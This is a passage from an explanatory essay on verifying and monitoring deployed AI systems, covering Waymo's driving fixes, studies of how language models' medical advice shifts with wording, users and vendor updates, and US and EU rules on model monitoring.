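A narrow restriction can fail if the company can't predict where the condition will arise. Waymo's April rule relied on weather controls and changes to its maps. CBS News reports that in May the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. Lists of planned closures have a similar weakness, since they don't cover a police car that begins to slow traffic after a crash. A ban on all freeway driving is much easier to enforce and check, but it also prevents many trips that would have been safe.

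Restrictions also prevent Waymo from gaining the experience needed to test a repair. Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Those specialists should record what the software was about to do whenever they take over, because an entry they prevent would otherwise look like a success by the software.

### What to verify after a fix

The company should first replay the recorded failures with the new software, along with altered versions that change details such as the cones, signs and lighting. It should set some closures aside and test on them only once the fix is finished.

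Next, the company needs to measure the error rate on real roads. If the old software entered one in every 500 closures, then by the 3/n rule the company needs 1,500 closures without an entry to show, at 95% confidence, that the new software does better. Showing that it enters fewer than one in 5,000 would require 15,000 closures without an entry. These should be separate closures rather than many cars passing the same one. Even if the fix works and the true rate is now one in 5,000, there is a 26% chance of at least one entry in 1,500 closures, so the company should decide beforehand what it will do after a single error.

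The company also has to set the standard that the fix must meet. Waymo compared its cars with human drivers, many of whom pass school buses illegally. Cars can pass buses illegally less often than people do and still break the law regularly, so doing better than human drivers doesn't show that a defect is gone.

A fix can also cause new errors. The June update gave construction zones more priority over other freeway hazards, so Waymo had to check that its cars still avoided the others. The school-bus fault arose when a change to one part of the software altered the effect of another. Engineers therefore need to test each release for every earlier failure, including those the release was not meant to affect.

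The company can release a fix to a few cars first and track errors per opportunity with the sequential tests described earlier. It should decide in advance what error rate would make it take the cars off the road again. The length of the trial should depend on the number of opportunities, because a period without errors may only mean that there were few opportunities for them. For example, the company can't test a school-bus fix during the summer holidays or a flood fix in a dry month.

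## Language models giving medical advice: rewording, real users and silent updates

Many people now ask a language model whether a symptom is serious or whether they need a doctor. A language model writes text piece by piece, each time choosing from a list of likely continuations. A company that offers a medical chatbot usually rents its model from a vendor such as OpenAI, which can replace the model at any time. Waymo, by contrast, writes its own software and can test each release before any car uses it.

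A sepsis alarm receives the same fields for every patient, but patients can describe the same headache to a chatbot in many different ways. The chatbot's answer can also vary when the wording is identical, because vendors normally let the model choose partly at random among likely continuations. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, describes two people who sent a chatbot very similar messages about the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. One such pair isn't enough to tell whether the wording or chance caused the difference.

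### Consistency, the worst answer and variation between runs

To separate the two causes, a tester has to put each case in several wordings and send each wording several times. Consistency is the share of pairs of wordings of the same case that get the same advice. Variation between runs is the share of pairs of identical messages that get different advice. Then

effect of wording = disagreement between wordings − disagreement between runs of one wording

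In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave each model summaries of clinical trials and asked either whether a treatment works or whether it does not work. Another model classified the conclusion of each answer. Two conclusions agreed 76.2% of the time when the researchers repeated the same question, and 72.0% when they reversed its framing. Reversing the framing therefore added about 4 percentage points of disagreement to the 24 that occurred anyway. In longer conversations, where the user kept pressing the same view, it added almost 8.

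For safety, the worst answer matters more than the typical one. Worst-case accuracy over a set of wordings is the share of cases in which the model is right on every wording:

worst-case accuracy = (1/n) Σ minₖ correct(i, k)

Here correct(i, k) is 1 if the model is right on wording k of case i, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on each of five wordings of the same 100 cases, so its average accuracy is also 90%. If it fails on the same ten cases every time, it is right on all five wordings in 90 cases. If each wording causes errors in a different ten cases, it is right on all five in 50. If the errors are independent, it is right on all five in about 59 cases on average (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

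Chance alone can also produce the 59%. A model that answers each case correctly 90% of the time, whatever the wording, would get all five answers right in about 59% of cases even if the five messages were identical. A tester should therefore report worst-case accuracy both for five runs of one wording and for five different wordings. Both figures can only fall as the tester adds runs or wordings, so they mean little without the number tried. As with attacks on image classifiers, a limited search gives only an upper bound on true worst-case accuracy.

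Average accuracy can hide much inconsistency. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about pathology slides. Rewording the questions had no detectable effect on accuracy, yet it changed 8% to 23% of the answers. This can happen when newly wrong answers balance newly right ones, or when one wrong answer replaces another. Repeated tests can also reveal poor worst-case results. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), performance on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, drops by a third in the worst case.

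A model may give consistent answers that are wrong. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), the most consistent model, Gemma 2, was also the least accurate, with 33% to 44% of its answers correct. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), by contrast, the best models were also the most consistent. In that study, consistency across two phrasings ranged from 43% to 98%, although most models were about equally accurate on both. Testers therefore need to measure accuracy and consistency separately.

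### Patient messages with irrelevant changes

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues at MIT (2025) tested whether medically irrelevant changes to a message alter the advice language models give. They used 61 questions paired with summaries of cancer patients and 147 health questions from Reddit, and left out conditions specific to one sex. They made nine altered versions of each message. Some swapped or removed the patient's gender, and others used hesitant or colourful language. The rest had exclamation marks, typing errors, extra spaces, or text entirely in capitals or lower case.

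GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med each answered every message three times. The smaller Llama model then recorded whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, visit a clinic, or have a test or referral. The researchers subtracted the changes that occurred when they re-ran the original message, so the table shows only the additional changes, in percentage points.

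| Decision | Changed advice, average alteration | Changed advice, colourful language | Wrong change to less care, average alteration | Wrong change to less care, colourful language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manage at home | 7.3 | 12.9 | 4.1 | 5.9 |
| Visit a clinic | 2.8 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Test or referral | 3.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 | 2.3 |

Changes in the models' advice towards managing at home rose by about 5 points. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes the main result as a 7% to 9% increase in such advice, but that range covers changes in both directions. Overall accuracy did not change, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the additional patients whom the models wrongly steered away from care.

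Women fared worse on the most important decisions. After the researchers added extra spaces to messages, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men. After most alterations, the models were also more likely to wrongly withdraw advice to visit a clinic if the patient was a woman. Gaps remained when the researchers removed all mention of gender and grouped patients by the gender each model inferred, so a developer can't remove the problem just by deleting "he" and "she" from messages.

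In a separate test, the models had to diagnose 1,333 cases, mostly from medical exams. Alterations lowered accuracy by an average of 7.5 points when the model received the whole case at once and 7.6 points when it questioned a simulated patient. Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that conversation amplifies the problem, but the two figures are practically the same.

Some alterations may be medically relevant. A colourful rewrite can turn "pain" into "really bad pain", and a doctor might reasonably respond to that. To check, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, gave original and altered cases to 36 medical students and four models. Changes of gender and style affected the models' decisions more than the students'. The students were more sensitive than the models to summaries written by a language model. When they read one instead of the original case, they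 recommended fewer tests and more care at home.

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, repeated the comparison with ten qualified doctors and five models. They counted the majority view of three doctors on the original case as the right answer. GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and individual doctors 90.5%. This method favours the doctors because their own votes help decide the right answer. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points when the cases used colourful language. MedGemma was the least accurate model on the original cases, but its accuracy never fell by more than 3.6 points.

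The researchers then kept only the cases in which the doctors' majority view stayed the same after the alteration. GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points on average, and the accuracy of two smaller open models, Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B, fell by 13 and 14. The doctors' accuracy changed by less than 1 point, partly because the cases were chosen for the stability of their answers. The models' losses are harder to dismiss, because most doctors saw no reason in these alterations to change their advice.

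The two main studies report errors in opposite directions, but their findings can both be true because the earlier study, from 2025, counts only changes towards less care as errors. That study emphasises patients wrongly told to stay at home, while *Sense and Sensitivity* finds that models recommend too much care, and more so after alterations. Developers should count both kinds of error, since needless visits take up appointments that other patients need.

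### Members of the public using the same models

Bean and colleagues tested the models with real people. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the best action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. In 2024 the researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home (mostly internet search). Participants had to choose an action and name the conditions they had considered.

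| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | At most 34.5% | At most 44.2% |

The people who used their own methods did no worse at choosing an action, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. The second column matters more for safety. The gap there is smaller than in the first column, partly because even the models alone chose the wrong action in almost half of cases.

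The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of their conversations with users, compared with about 95% when they had the whole scenario. This first drop in performance reflects a distribution shift in the inputs, because users typed only what they thought worth mentioning, whereas the test gave the models every important fact in order. Of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, 16 began with incomplete information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those.

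*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this the preformulation gap, because someone has already drawn out the facts before the test begins. Doctors do this themselves when they take a patient's history. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the referral letter and history were enough to reach the final diagnosis in 66.

A second, larger loss came after the model answered. A relevant condition appeared in about two-thirds of the conversations but in only about one-third of the participants' final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and participants were little better than chance at picking the correct ones. A test of the model's answers can't detect this loss because it doesn't measure the person's decision, which is what matters in use.

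Tests without human participants did not predict either loss. Some models scored over 80% on exam questions about the conditions in a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people using them got that scenario right. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients chose the right action 57% of the time, and their results for each scenario were only weakly related to those of real people. They also varied too little. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients were right or all ten were wrong.

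CNA Lifestyle's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* reports that OpenAI says it has phased out the tested model and that its newer models handle health questions much better. Ethan Goh of Stanford University noted that people may behave differently when the symptoms are their own. Both points are fair, but more medical knowledge would mainly improve the 95%. To close the gap, a model would have to prompt users for missing facts and make its most important advice hard to overlook.

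### What tests of newer models found in 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the first independent safety test, which found that the service may fail to send serious cases to emergency care. In the test, ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies.

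Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues examined that figure in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026). The figure is based on four written cases, each in 16 versions, covering asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The two asthma cases account for 28 of the 33 errors. The original test required the model to answer with one of four letters and banned it from asking questions.

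The researchers gave the test's 60 basic cases to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They varied the wording of the case and the form of the answer separately.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable advice, all cases | Not urgent enough, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
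| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's own style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

These models seem to have become less sensitive to a patient's style. When they had to answer with a letter, they did slightly better on the patient-style messages than on the original ones. The answer format made a much larger difference to the emergency cases. Every free-text answer that counted as an error advised care within 24 to 48 hours. A typical answer to the ketoacidosis case without test results told the patient to check their glucose and ketones, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high.

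Fraile Navarro and colleagues consider such advice defensible as the first step in a conversation, and a doctor who reviewed two of the answers rated them safe. But the advice is safe only if the patient does the checks and acts on the result. About 60% of all free-text answers depended on information the model did not have, and participants in Bean and colleagues' study often did not supply such information. Because a single answer can't show whether the advice is safe, Fraile Navarro and colleagues call for tests in which the model may ask questions and receives scripted replies.

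Some inconsistency also remains. Two emergency cases, one of asthma and one of ketoacidosis, were each presented in 16 versions that varied the patient's race, gender and other circumstances. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in every version, but Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 7 of the asthma versions and 9 of the ketoacidosis versions. *PSEBench* (2026), which tests how models assess reports of safety incidents in hospitals, found that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro usually reached the right verdict but behaved inconsistently when they had to interact. Several open models were poor at noticing missing information.

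Small open models, which a clinic can run on its own computers, still have trouble with patients' language. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) tested 12 such models on 1,000 exam cases, each retold in a clinical voice and in two personal ones. The models made 26% more errors on the personal versions. In one case, a patient with dementia said, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Most of the models wrongly chose a form of dementia known for visual hallucinations, although they had answered correctly when the clinical version said "no hallucinations".

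Telling the models to ignore the patient's style helped little. Accuracy fell by 4.7 points instead of 9.8 when the same model first rewrote the message as a clinical summary and then answered from the summary. The model sometimes invented details in the summary, so a clinic that uses this method should let patients correct it. The personal versions were longer and often added details, so style may not explain the whole difference.

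Adding personal details can also change answers. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), putting a demographic description before a case changed 20.3% of answers. For one model, several of the descriptions each changed more than 60%. These stress tests were deliberately artificial, so they don't show how often real messages cause such changes.

### The dispute over changes to ChatGPT in 2023

A vendor's update can change a chatbot's advice even if users send the same messages. In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 98% to 2%, and the share of the programs it wrote that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took this as proof that the model had become less capable.

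The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime. In their tests, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so the model's usual answer had changed rather than its ability. The programs failed because the newer version put formatting marks around the code and the test did not remove them. Chen and colleagues then added numbers that were not prime, and accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%. A model that always answered "prime" could not have scored 84% on that balanced test, so the objection doesn't explain the whole change.

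For a company that depends on the model, a change in how answers are presented can do as much damage as a lost ability. If the company's software runs the model's code automatically, the formatting marks stop the code from working. Likewise, if a medical app checks the first sentence for the word "emergency" and an update moves that advice to the end, the app may stop showing the warning even though the model's medical knowledge is the same.

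Comparing two versions three months apart also can't show when a change happened. *ChatLog* (2023) therefore recorded ChatGPT's answers to fixed sets of questions monthly and daily. A company can do the same on a small scale by sending its model a few dozen fixed questions each day and applying a sequential test to the results.

### Fixed versions, regression tests and sampled conversations

Companies can now usually avoid silent updates by requesting a dated version of a model instead of the latest one. This only postpones the change, because vendors eventually retire old versions, as OpenAI did with the version used in the study by Bean and colleagues. A fixed version also isn't updated with new drugs or guidelines, so its advice can become wrong. People who use a consumer chatbot generally can't keep the version fixed.

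Before each switch, the company should run a regression test by giving the old and new versions the same cases and looking for errors that only the new one makes.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 440 | 15 |
| Old version wrong | 25 | 20 |

Accuracy rises from 91% to 93%. The new version gets 25 cases right that the old one got wrong, but it fails on 15 that the old one got right. Only these 40 cases help to decide which version is better. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 15% of the time, so the improvement is uncertain. The company should also run the old version twice. If 12 cases go from right to wrong between those runs, most of the 15 new errors may be ordinary variation. A doctor should still read all 15, because one missed heart attack matters more than several needless appointments.

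Emergencies need a larger test set of their own. By the 3/n rule, the model must handle 300 separate emergency cases without an error to show at 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1% for cases like those. Testing 60 cases in five wordings each would not be enough. The company should keep the cases private, because models may have learned the answers to published tests. It should also repeat the test whenever it changes its instructions to the model. In a single run by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, an instruction to reason like a frontline clinician raised GPT-5.4's accuracy to 88%, higher than with any format in the table above. Rules may not require any of this. US guidance on banks' models, for example, excludes generative AI.

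After release, doctors need to review a sample of real conversations, with users' consent and names removed. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a missed emergency, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of including none. The company should therefore sample more heavily from conversations that mention symptoms such as chest pain, then weight the results to correct for the oversampling. It can score the remaining conversations automatically if it uses the doctors' labels to correct the scores.

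Those labels are opinions, not confirmed diagnoses. Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked a doctor to review 15 disputed answers, and the doctor's own choice of urgency fell within the test's accepted range for only 6. At least two doctors should therefore judge the serious cases independently. A transcript also leaves out symptoms the user never mentioned and what they did afterwards. Users can be asked about both in a short message a few days later, though those who reply may not be typical.

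A company can measure these losses directly by testing a model with members of the public before a major update. Bean and colleagues collected 2,400 responses in eight weeks and paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 in total. Even with the added cost of staff and recruitment, a company that serves millions of people could afford to repeat such a test for every new model.

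## What US and EU rules require of firms

Blind rereading of scans, tests with real users and small loans to randomly chosen rejected applicants all cost money, and a firm under commercial pressure may skip them unless a regulator requires them. US and EU regulators expect firms to monitor models in banking and medicine, but their general rules don't specify how accurate or well calibrated a model must remain. The table compares the rules on four points. "High-risk" is the EU's legal category for AI systems in sensitive uses such as credit scoring, and a "provider" is the company that develops such a system or sells it under its own name.

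| | US banks | US medical devices | EU high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should monitor | The bank, even if it bought the model | The manufacturer, which must report malfunctions, injuries and deaths | The provider, with help from the organisations that use the system |
| Who chooses the metrics | The bank | The manufacturer, subject to review before sale | The provider, guided by technical standards |
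| What triggers action | Results outside the bank's own thresholds | A reportable event, or an update that fails its planned test | A breach of the law's requirements, or a serious incident |
| What follows if a firm does nothing | No criticism for ignoring the guidance, but possible action over unsafe practices | Possible seizure or a court order if the firm departs from an approved update plan | Once the rules apply, fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

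### US banks: thresholds that each bank sets for itself

SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued in April 2011, was the main US guidance on banks' models for 15 years. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017. SR 11-7 advised banks to check the reasoning behind each model, monitor it in use, compare its predictions with outcomes, and review it at least once a year. For models that forecast far ahead, it advised them to start with early-warning measures soon after launch instead of waiting for the final outcomes.

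On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced this document with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which keeps the same main tasks. Validation tests whether a model performs as expected and what its limits are, normally before the bank first uses it. If the bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, it should consider limiting the model's use or watching the model more closely. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what later happened. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works when products, customers, data or markets change.

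For a lender, tracking the mix of applicants would count as ongoing monitoring, and comparing predicted with actual defaults for each vintage would count as outcomes analysis. But SR 26-2 no longer recommends a yearly review, and its passages on outcomes analysis and monitoring don't mention early-warning measures. The bank decides how often to check and which results call for a response.

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also apply to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models. The FDIC set a similar threshold at $1 billion when it adopted SR 11-7. The new threshold matters for lending through companies like Upstart, which supply the same model to many lenders. A large bank should validate and monitor a model it buys, even if the vendor withholds the code and data. But several small banks using the same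 vendor's model could all make the same mistake at once, and the guidance might not be aimed at any of them.

The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. Banks must still decide how to control these tools themselves. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the change, announced plans for a request for information on banks' use of AI, including these systems. The OCC also withdrew its handbook on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models.

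SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. The legal change is smaller than it seems, because SR 11-7 was also guidance, and rules that the Federal Reserve and the other agencies adopted in 2021 already barred examiners from criticising a bank merely for departing from guidance. The agencies can still act if poor model management leads a bank to break the law or adopt unsafe or unsound practices.

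There are good reasons to let banks choose their own thresholds. The right threshold depends on what errors cost, and a lender that can repossess a car loses less from a default than one whose loans are unsecured. Fixed limits can also mislead, as the customary PSI limits do when samples are small. Rigid expectations can waste effort. In 2025 the OCC had to explain that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year, which suggests that some thought it did.

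The weakness of the guidance is that a bank can set its threshold so high that it never has to act. If a bank had used LendingClub's 2013 default rate to forecast defaults on the 2016 loans, it would have seen 49% more defaults than expected. It would have had to respond if its policy required action at a 10% excess, but not if the threshold was 50%, and the guidance allows either. Supervisors may not object until the practice becomes unsafe, and by then many of the loans will have defaulted.

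The guidance also defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so wrongly refusing an applicant counts only if it costs the bank money or breaks another law. SR 11-7 referred more broadly to adverse consequences, although it too dealt mainly with harm to the bank.

Letting banks choose their own thresholds is easier to justify than making everything flexible. The agencies could have let small and large lenders use different thresholds while still expecting each bank to set its threshold before seeing the results, record its reasons, and use early signals when outcomes take a year to arrive.

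### US medical devices: approval for planned updates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including many AI products, before companies can sell them. A manufacturer generally needs another review for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This requirement discourages companies from retraining a model, even when retraining would help patients. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve a set of future changes in advance. The FDA's current guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

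A plan has three parts. The first describes the changes the company intends to make. The second, the modification protocol, sets out how the company will develop and test each change and what results the change must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks.

For example, the maker of a brain-haemorrhage detector might plan to retrain it for a new brand of scanner. The protocol could require a sensitivity of at least 90% on scans from the new scanners and a drop of no more than 2 percentage points on scans from the old ones. If the retrained model reached 92% on the new scanners and stayed within the limit on the old ones, the company could release it without another review. If it reached only 87% on the new scanners, the company could not release it under the plan.

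An earlier version of the guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), explains what makes such a test credible. Test data should be separate from the training data and generally come from several sites that supplied none of it. In the tumour study, a test at a new hospital exposed CORAL's weakness. The test data should also represent the patients and settings for which the company sells the device.

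The guidance consists of recommendations, but the plans are legally binding once the FDA approves them. If a company departs from its plan, the FDA would generally regard the device as "adulterated" and "misbranded", which means it may not be sold. The FDA can then seek to seize the product or obtain a court order. A rival that seeks clearance by comparing its device with this one must use the version from before any changes made under the plan, so that changes the FDA has not separately reviewed don't become the standard for new products.

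These plans handle updates well because the company commits to a metric and a threshold before it knows the result. But they cover only changes the manufacturer makes. The intensive-care model System A lost calibration even though nobody had changed it. A device that declines this way has not departed from its plan, so the FDA has no reason under the plan to step in.

On September 30, 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in use, according to Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the agency notes that companies evaluate many of these devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. It asked which metrics hospitals and companies use, over what period, where the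 data come from, what prompts a closer look, and how they define a decline in performance. A regulator would need answers to these questions before it could write a binding rule. The FDA said the request was for discussion only and did not propose a policy.

The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2025) replied that continuous monitoring for drift should be standard practice. It recommended measuring patient outcomes, safety, usability and performance in subgroups as well as accuracy. It also suggested a system like the one for tracking the side effects of medicines, with set triggers for retesting or correcting a device. AMIA did not propose values for those triggers, although choosing them is the hardest part.

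In its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the American Hospital Association, which has nearly 5,000 member organisations, argues that vendors must be responsible for the AI tools they sell because hospitals often can't see how they work. It wants standards for vendors that include metrics, thresholds for further evaluation and a duty to tell users how a product is performing. The required monitoring could range from periodic retesting to constant surveillance, depending on the risk. The association says many rural and safety-net hospitals have not adopted AI because they lack the staff to monitor it.

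Hospitals have an obvious interest in passing the cost to vendors, but the argument about access is sound. The association also points out that manufacturers have to report adverse events, but the form has categories only for malfunctions, injuries and deaths. If a haemorrhage detector misses more bleeds after a hospital changes scanners, but radiologists catch them all, the decline may go unreported. The association suggests adding fields for the stability of the algorithm and for differences between the training data and current patients. Those fields would be useful only if someone had measured both, so the form can't replace routine sampling.

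US law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions if they can review its recommendations independently. The American Hospital Association wants the FDA to confirm that monitoring standards would not apply to this software. Hospitals build some of these tools for only a few months' use, and heavy requirements would discourage them from doing so. However, such software can drift as badly as a regulated device, and the exemption relies on staff reviewing every recommendation, which they may be too busy to do.

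The FDA had not turned the comments on drift into binding monitoring rules by early October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency's priorities for the following 12 months included finalising its guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life. The FDA published the draft in January 2025, before it asked for those comments.

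The FDA has also begun to consider generative AI. On August 18, 2026, it announced a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and it accepted comments until October 19 (FDA, 2026). The paper covers monitoring after sale but sets no policy. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that manufacturers may need to monitor the underlying foundation model as well as their own product. This would address silent updates by a vendor, as long as the vendor tells the manufacturer about them or the manufacturer tests for them.

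According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for more monitoring afterwards. It is also considering how to assess risk over whole conversations, which would suit medical chatbots better than tests with a single answer.

Less testing before sale would bring useful products to patients sooner, but it relies on monitoring that can find the remaining errors. If a chatbot makes no errors in testing, the 3/n rule puts the upper limit on its error rate at 1% after 300 emergency cases, but at 3% after only 100. The company would then have to search real conversations for any errors the smaller test missed, and those conversations seldom reveal the true outcome.

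### The EU AI Act: general duties and late standards

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be robust. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness and AI in medical devices that need an outside body's approval. Cars and aircraft come mainly under their own safety laws, so EASA is writing separate rules for aviation.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which metrics they used. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those caused by their surroundings or by interaction with people and other systems. Backup systems can help. If a system continues to learn after release, the provider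 must limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into its inputs. The cybersecurity requirement covers deliberate attacks, such as tampering with training data or altering inputs to cause a mistake.

The article therefore covers much of what researchers mean by robustness, but nobody can test compliance with it because it doesn't specify the performance measure, the changes a system must withstand or how much performance it may lose. A provider of a sepsis alarm could choose a flattering measure and still report it accurately. The Tufts results for Epic's model showed that a buyer needs to know both the AUROC and whether the provider counted hospital stays or predictions.

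Article 72 requires providers to have a plan for monitoring systems after sale. They must collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its life, in proportion to its risks, and use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Organisations that use the system may supply the data. Under other articles, they must monitor the system according to its instructions and alert the provider to risks. A provider that finds a breach must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system. Providers generally have 15 days to report a serious incident. Banks can meet some of these duties by following governance rules that already apply to them.

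The Act gives firms a stronger reason to monitor than US guidance for banks does, because they face fines. It also places the main duty on the company that built the model, whereas US bank regulators place it on the bank that uses the model. The EU's approach suits a small hospital that can't inspect the software it buys, but the company that built it needs diagnoses from the hospital to measure the software's errors.

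Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. A provider that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. In 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards by April 2025. They missed that date and in October 2025 adopted special measures intended to make the main standards available by the end of 2026. Existing international standards are an imperfect substitute. Rao and colleagues cite a study which found that the ISO standards it assessed define AI systems differently from the Act.

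The delay was a major reason for postponing the rules. Amendments in 2026 moved the start date of the duties for credit scoring and other listed uses from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and of those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. Lenders in the EU therefore have another year before they must comply with Articles 15 and 72, but other laws on lending and data already apply.

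The postponement gives firms time to use the standards, but it also extends an exemption. The high-risk rules generally cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after they take effect. If a lender launched a model in late 2027 and economic changes later made its predictions inaccurate, the system might remain outside Article 72 as long as nobody redesigned it. Like the FDA's change control plans, the EU rules give more weight to changes in the model than to changes in the conditions in which it is used.

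### Whether firms can do what the rules ask

NIST's March 2026 report on monitoring offers a way to judge whether these demands are realistic. Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops, attended by 33, 26 and 157 people from government, industry and research. They sorted their findings into six kinds of monitoring.

| Kind of monitoring | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended |
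| Operational | Whether the service and its equipment run reliably |
| Human factors | How people use the system and whether they understand it |
| Security | Whether attackers can exploit or misuse it |
| Compliance | Whether it follows laws and other rules |
| Large-scale impacts | How it affects society |

The report collects experts' opinions and doesn't measure how common each problem is. It also focuses on generative AI, so some of the problems it describes are less serious for a credit model with a fixed list of inputs. Still, many of the problems correspond closely to duties in the rules.

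Participants wanted to know how to establish a baseline and how large a deviation should prompt action. The rules for banks and the AI Act leave that decision to firms. Setting the limit for a conventional model is difficult but possible, because a firm can derive it from how much harm each kind of error does. Disagreement about that harm does not excuse firms from setting a limit, but it is a reason for regulators to require them to explain their choice.

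A lack of reliable labels is a more serious obstacle, since lenders get them late and the makers of medical chatbots may never get them. The Federal Reserve accommodates such differences by letting the method depend on the available data. Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout a system's life. No firm can guarantee this when the relation between inputs and outcomes may change, but a firm can realistically promise to check for a decline and respond to it.

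Participants also asked who should do the monitoring. Vendors often can't see how customers use their systems, and customers can't see how the systems work. Rao and colleagues add that activity logs may contain personal data that a firm can't legally share without consent. Article 72 will therefore require contracts under which hospitals and lenders send the provider enough data to measure errors.

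Vendors given the whole task could also miss a problem at one hospital if they pooled the results. If a product has an error rate of 5% at 100 hospitals of equal size and the rate at one rises to 20%, the overall rate rises only to 5.15%, and the vendor would probably not notice. Separate results for each hospital would reveal the problem but require labels from each one. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 145 labelled cases with the betting method described earlier. A hospital with 200 head scans a day could supply these in a day, while one with five a day would need a month even if radiologists reread every scan. A fair rule would have the vendor pay for this work and the hospital provide the scans.

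Firms also have little reason to publish incidents, and some see monitoring as an expense customers won't pay for. One participant asked, "How do we trust internal compliance monitoring when there are many compliance failures?" The question applies most directly to US banks, which set their own thresholds and judge their own results. Only supervisors, not the public, can inspect a bank's records. Regulators of driverless cars have less need to trust a company's own account, because police and road workers can see a car enter a closed lane, and California could ban Waymo from freeways on such evidence.

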